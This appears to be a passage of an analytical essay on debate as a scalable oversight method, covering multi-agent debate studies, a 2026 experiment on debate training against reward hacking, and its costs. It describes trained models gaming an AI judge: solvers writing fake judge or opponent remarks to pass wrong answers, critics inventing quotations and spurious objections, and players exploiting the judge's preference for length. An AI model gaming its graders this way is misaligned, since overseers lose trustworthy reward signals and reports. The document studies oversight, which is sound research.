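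Mixing models also improves voting, so the fair comparison for a mixed debate is a vote among the same models. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* made that comparison with 80 teams of three different models. The debates were right 88.4% of the time and votes with nine samples from the same models were right 89.4% of the time, a small but significant difference. Teams with more capable members did better, whether or not those members were diverse.

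Yet mixed teams corrected themselves more often, overturning 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. This is promising for anyone choosing a critic, because a model that doesn't share a proposer's consistent error can find it more easily. But the mixed teams still did slightly worse than the vote, so the result doesn't show that such a critic would be worth the compute it uses.

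Models can't vote when their output is free text. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) had models discuss their responses to red-teaming prompts, which are designed to provoke harmful output. In each round, the models read all earlier responses and could criticise them or revise their own. A separate evaluator labelled every response safe or unsafe. In some versions, one model attacked a response while another defended it, or a questioner asked for evidence.

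On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, debate alone reduced unsafe responses by up to 17.7%. The reduction exceeded 23.5% when the system also stored and reused lessons from past failures. Asad and colleagues argue that a model reviewing its own work may miss mistakes that its peers can point out.

The reductions are evidence that discussion can change behaviour that a vote can't easily address, but on their own they don't separate the effect of peers from the effect of thinking again. If one model reviewed its own response with as many tokens and became equally safe, the peers would have added nothing. The debaters could also share a blind spot that survives the discussion, so Asad and colleagues keep the evaluator separate from them.

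### What would have to hold for a weaker judge

Four conditions would have to hold before the losses of multi-agent debate could count as evidence against oversight debate.

Tests in which the judge sees the same evidence as the debaters don't apply to a judge who hasn't read the captain's story. They are more relevant to the mathematics and programming tasks in which the judge can see the whole problem.

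In these experiments, the user trusts the model that votes. None of them includes a model that misleads on purpose, so they can't show whether debate would protect against such a model better than voting would.

Much of the harm in these studies comes from agents that drop a right answer to join the majority. Debaters with assigned sides can't do that, but the critic in proposer-critic debate is free to agree with the proposer. Its agreement isn't proof that the answer is right, since five debaters settled on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions.

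A judge reacts to arguments as the debaters do, so the threshold for a helpful round can also be applied to the judge. If a debate corrects 60% of a judge's wrong verdicts and turns 10% of the right ones wrong, it helps any judge whose initial accuracy is below 86%. If both rates are 20%, it helps only judges who start below 50%. A weak judge has more errors to correct but may also be easier to mislead, so both rates need to be measured for each judge. Accuracy before and after a debate isn't enough to work them out, because many combinations of the two rates produce the same change.

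The token-window model may apply more directly to a human judge with limited time. Someone who has nine minutes and reads 200 words a minute needs half of that time to read a 900-word debate. Doubling the transcript's length would leave no time to think, even if the additional speeches were good. Nguyen and colleagues tested only language models, but an experiment with human judges could check this by varying the length of a debate while keeping the judge's total time fixed.

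## Paying once in training or again for every answer

The estimates so far, including the one Zvi Mowshowitz published in *AI #72* (2024), assume that every answer requires a new debate. Mowshowitz also complained that the study by Kenton and colleagues didn't discuss compute. One of the study's authors replied that Mowshowitz was counting the wrong cost, because debate is meant to supply the reward while a model is being trained. Afterwards, the author argued, a user would typically draw a single answer from the trained model, so the cost of training is spread over all later use. The author saw little advantage in debate at inference time, except perhaps for monitoring, and expected the group to be better able to estimate the cost of training after its next project.

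The reply moves compute from serving requests to producing training material. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* calls these uses inference-at-deployment and inference-during-training. The move works only if training makes the model's first answer truthful, if this carries over to new kinds of question, and if nobody needs the debate once the model is in use. In 2024 the group had not yet trained any debaters, so the study offered no evidence on these points.

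### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since tested the first of these conditions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using mathematics problems at roughly the level of the American AIME competition. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model gives the ratings instead of people. Reward hacking means the model learns to get higher ratings from the judge without getting better at the task.

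The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems, and the larger model started slightly below that but soon overtook it. There were four conditions:

1. With no critic, the model writes a solution and the judge decides whether the final answer is right.
2. With a critic, the same model also plays an opponent who reads the solution and criticises it, and the judge reads both.
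3. With a critic and a rebuttal, the solver replies to the criticism before the judge decides.
4. With an answer key, there is no judge, and the solver earns a reward only for right answers. This shows roughly how much the model could learn from perfect feedback.

The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. Only the fourth condition used the answer key for training. The other three used it to measure how accurate the solver and the judge were.

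For the judge, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right ones that it rejects, then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Suppose 75 out of 100 solutions are right. A judge that accepts 70 of them, along with 10 of the wrong ones, has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.58. If the solver then learns to persuade the judge, the judge might accept all 75 right solutions and 22 of the 25 wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.80 to 0.97, while the MCC would fall to 0.30. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues treat a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

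| Training | Solver's reward | Judge's MCC | Solver's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | Keeps rising | Falls steadily | Peaks at 72.6%, then declines |
| Critic | Rises more slowly | Stable for much longer | Peaks at 74.7% and stays near it |
| Answer key | From the key | No judge | Peaks at 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training with the answer key. The gain was small, at two points, and the calculation that makes it look nearly certain wrongly treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't decline afterwards. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy peaks, so can't stop training at that point.

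Thirty percent of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained remarks in the voice of the judge or an imaginary opponent. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, and the question is how many typing orders remain possible after lunch. The solver answered 128 and added that the opponent couldn't find any flaws, and the judge accepted the answer. The solver had counted only the orders in which the last letter arrives after lunch and is typed first. That letter could also arrive later or have been typed already, which brings the count to 704.

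To keep training stable with two players, the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate of the runs without a critic, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in reward hacking could be due to this slower learning. It probably doesn't explain all of the delay, since accuracy in the debate runs had levelled off about 40% of the way through, and by then neither player was clearly improving against earlier versions of the other. A run without a critic at the lower learning rate would help to settle this.

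### When a rebuttal is worth its compute

In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal gave no advantage. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge stayed reliable longest with a critic and a rebuttal, next longest with a critic alone, and for the shortest time with neither. Accuracy followed the same order. Training with the weakened judge, a critic and a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and a critic alone.

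Rebuttals hardly changed any verdicts when Elasky and colleagues tested them at inference time, but *When does debate help a weak judge?* cautions that they may still be useful in training. The runs with a weakened judge support this, since more turns made the judge more reliable. However, the rebuttals were not arguments anyone would want a model to learn. Critics invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and solvers answered in bold type and capital letters.

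### Players who learn to beat the judge

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. A limit of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this but left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. They report that in a similar experiment with easier problems, by Wells and colleagues (2026), the solver also became more accurate, while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

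Rewards also outweighed instructions. The usual prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, because conceding earned no reward. This effect was helpful when the prompt instructed the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. After about a fifth of the training, the solver no longer followed that instruction, and its accuracy eventually peaked at about the usual level. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to change than one prompted to deceive.

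Methods of improving the reward that used less compute did not work. A critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver did no better than no critic. Showing the judge two solutions at a time, with the total number of judgements kept about equal, led to faster reward hacking.

### How much of the reply has evidence

There is now evidence that debate training improves the first answer for this kind of mathematics. The 74.7% is the accuracy of single solutions, so a user would get it without paying for a critic or a judge. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) gives some further support. It used criticism from a weak model to improve a strong model's answers at inference time, then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received the criticism. But a solver can reach the right final number by faulty reasoning, so a right number doesn't guarantee a truthful answer.

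There is no such evidence for new kinds of question. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues split one pool of problems at random and trained on half of them, so the test problems were new but of the same kind. The reward from a judge carried over to the test problems better than the reward from an answer key did. They conclude that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning to do the mathematics, perhaps because a judge has the same weaknesses on every question. If so, tricks that work on the judge could spread to new subjects more readily than mathematical skill does.

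The experiment also doesn't show that users can do without the debate. A quarter of the trained model's answers are still wrong, and users can't tell which ones. Among the theoretical proposals, Irving and colleagues expected users of a trained model to skip the debate, while doubly-efficient debate still requires it after training.

### What debate training costs

The 2026 study lists the extra demands of debate training but gives no total. Debate training takes more steps to reach its peak. One model also has to learn both roles, which may interfere with each other, and keeping two separate models would double the memory needed. The software is also more complex.

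We can estimate part of the total from the training procedure, which picks one turn at random for each problem, samples several versions of it and plays each debate to the end. If there are n versions, training without a critic generates n solutions. Training with a critic generates n solutions and n criticisms when it picks the solver's turn, and one solution and n criticisms when it picks the critic's. That averages about 1.5n outputs, or 2n with a rebuttal, while the number of verdicts stays the same. If the solver's progress were proportional to the learning rate and to its share of the batch, debate training would also need eight times as many steps, and so about twelve times as many outputs from the larger model. This crude estimate suggests that the number of steps adds much more to the total than the length of each debate.

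If debate training costs X more than ordinary training, it adds X divided by the number of later answers to the cost of each one. Training pays for itself once the number of answers exceeds X divided by the difference in cost between a debated answer and a single one. Suppose X is $1 million and the alternative is to run the 26.2-cent debate about the captain for every question. A single answer costs 3.8 cents, 22.4 cents less than the debate, so training pays for itself after about 4.5 million answers. Spread over 100 million answers, it adds one cent to each.

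If the alternative is a single criticism at about 4.2 cents, the break-even point rises to about 24 million answers, because training saves less per answer when checking answers in use is cheaper.

A company with 100,000 questions a day would reach 4.5 million in about six weeks, but one with 10,000 a day would need almost 15 months. By then it may have replaced the model. In *AI #72*, Mowshowitz mentions a developer who had mostly given up fine-tuning because by the time the work was finished, a new model had made it obsolete.

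Falling prices also delay the break-even point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* responds to the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues that inference is a lasting burden because developers pay for it with every use and can't spread it out like the cost of training. Epoch AI counters that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. Suppose the price of inference halves each year and the company handles 5,000 questions a day. Training saves it about $409,000 in the first year and half as much in each year after that. The total savings would never exceed $818,000, so the company would never recover its million dollars.

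These calculations compare only costs, and they assume that a single answer from the debate-trained model is as valuable as a debated answer from an ordinary one, which nobody has shown. If we compare single answers from both models instead, the debate-trained model is right 2.1 percentage points more often. Over 100 million answers, that is 2.1 million more right answers, at about 47 cents each. This could understate the benefit of debate training, because the comparison is with ordinary training stopped at its best point.

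Human judges would change X considerably, since 100,000 verdicts at $5.40 each would cost $540,000. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* raises the possibility that larger models will learn from far fewer examples, in which case it might be best to buy fewer, much more expensive verdicts. The same $540,000 would buy a thousand verdicts at $540 each, enough for a judge to spend about fifteen hours on each debate.

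### Debating a sample of answers

A developer can also train with debate and then keep debating some answers after deployment. If a debated answer costs k times as much as an undebated one and a share p of answers is debated, the average answer costs 1 + p(k − 1) times as much as an undebated one. Debating 5% of answers at ten times the cost raises the average by 45%. At the captain's story's ratio of 6.9, debating the same share raises it by about 30%.

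Random sampling is unlikely to catch any particular misleading answer. If the judge rejects 80% of misleading answers after a debate, debating a random 5% of all answers catches only 4% of the misleading ones. Sampling is better at detecting a model that misleads users repeatedly. If a model does so in 100 out of 10,000 answers, the sample has a 98% chance of catching at least one.

However, false alarms make such a pattern hard to see. About five of the 500 answers in the sample are misleading. If the judge also wrongly rejects 10% of the sound answers, it raises about 54 alarms, of which only four are real. Somebody has to investigate them all, because there would be about 50 alarms, give or take seven, even if no answers were misleading. A critic trained like the one in the 2026 study would not help sort them, since that critic objected to nearly everything by the end of training.

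If the debate takes place before an answer is delivered, users whose answers are sampled have to wait for several model calls in a row. Running it after delivery avoids this wait and lets the developer choose the sample after the model has answered, so the model can't behave better on the answers that will be checked. The developer then pays for the debate on top of the original answer. For the captain's story, this raises the average cost by 34%, or by 17% at Anthropic's half price for batch work.

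Debates held after an answer is delivered can show the developer that the model is failing on a new kind of question, which the training experiment could not test. But the user already has the bad answer by then. The developer can still correct a misreading of a short story, but a correction comes too late if the answer was an instruction to transfer money and a bank has already carried it out.
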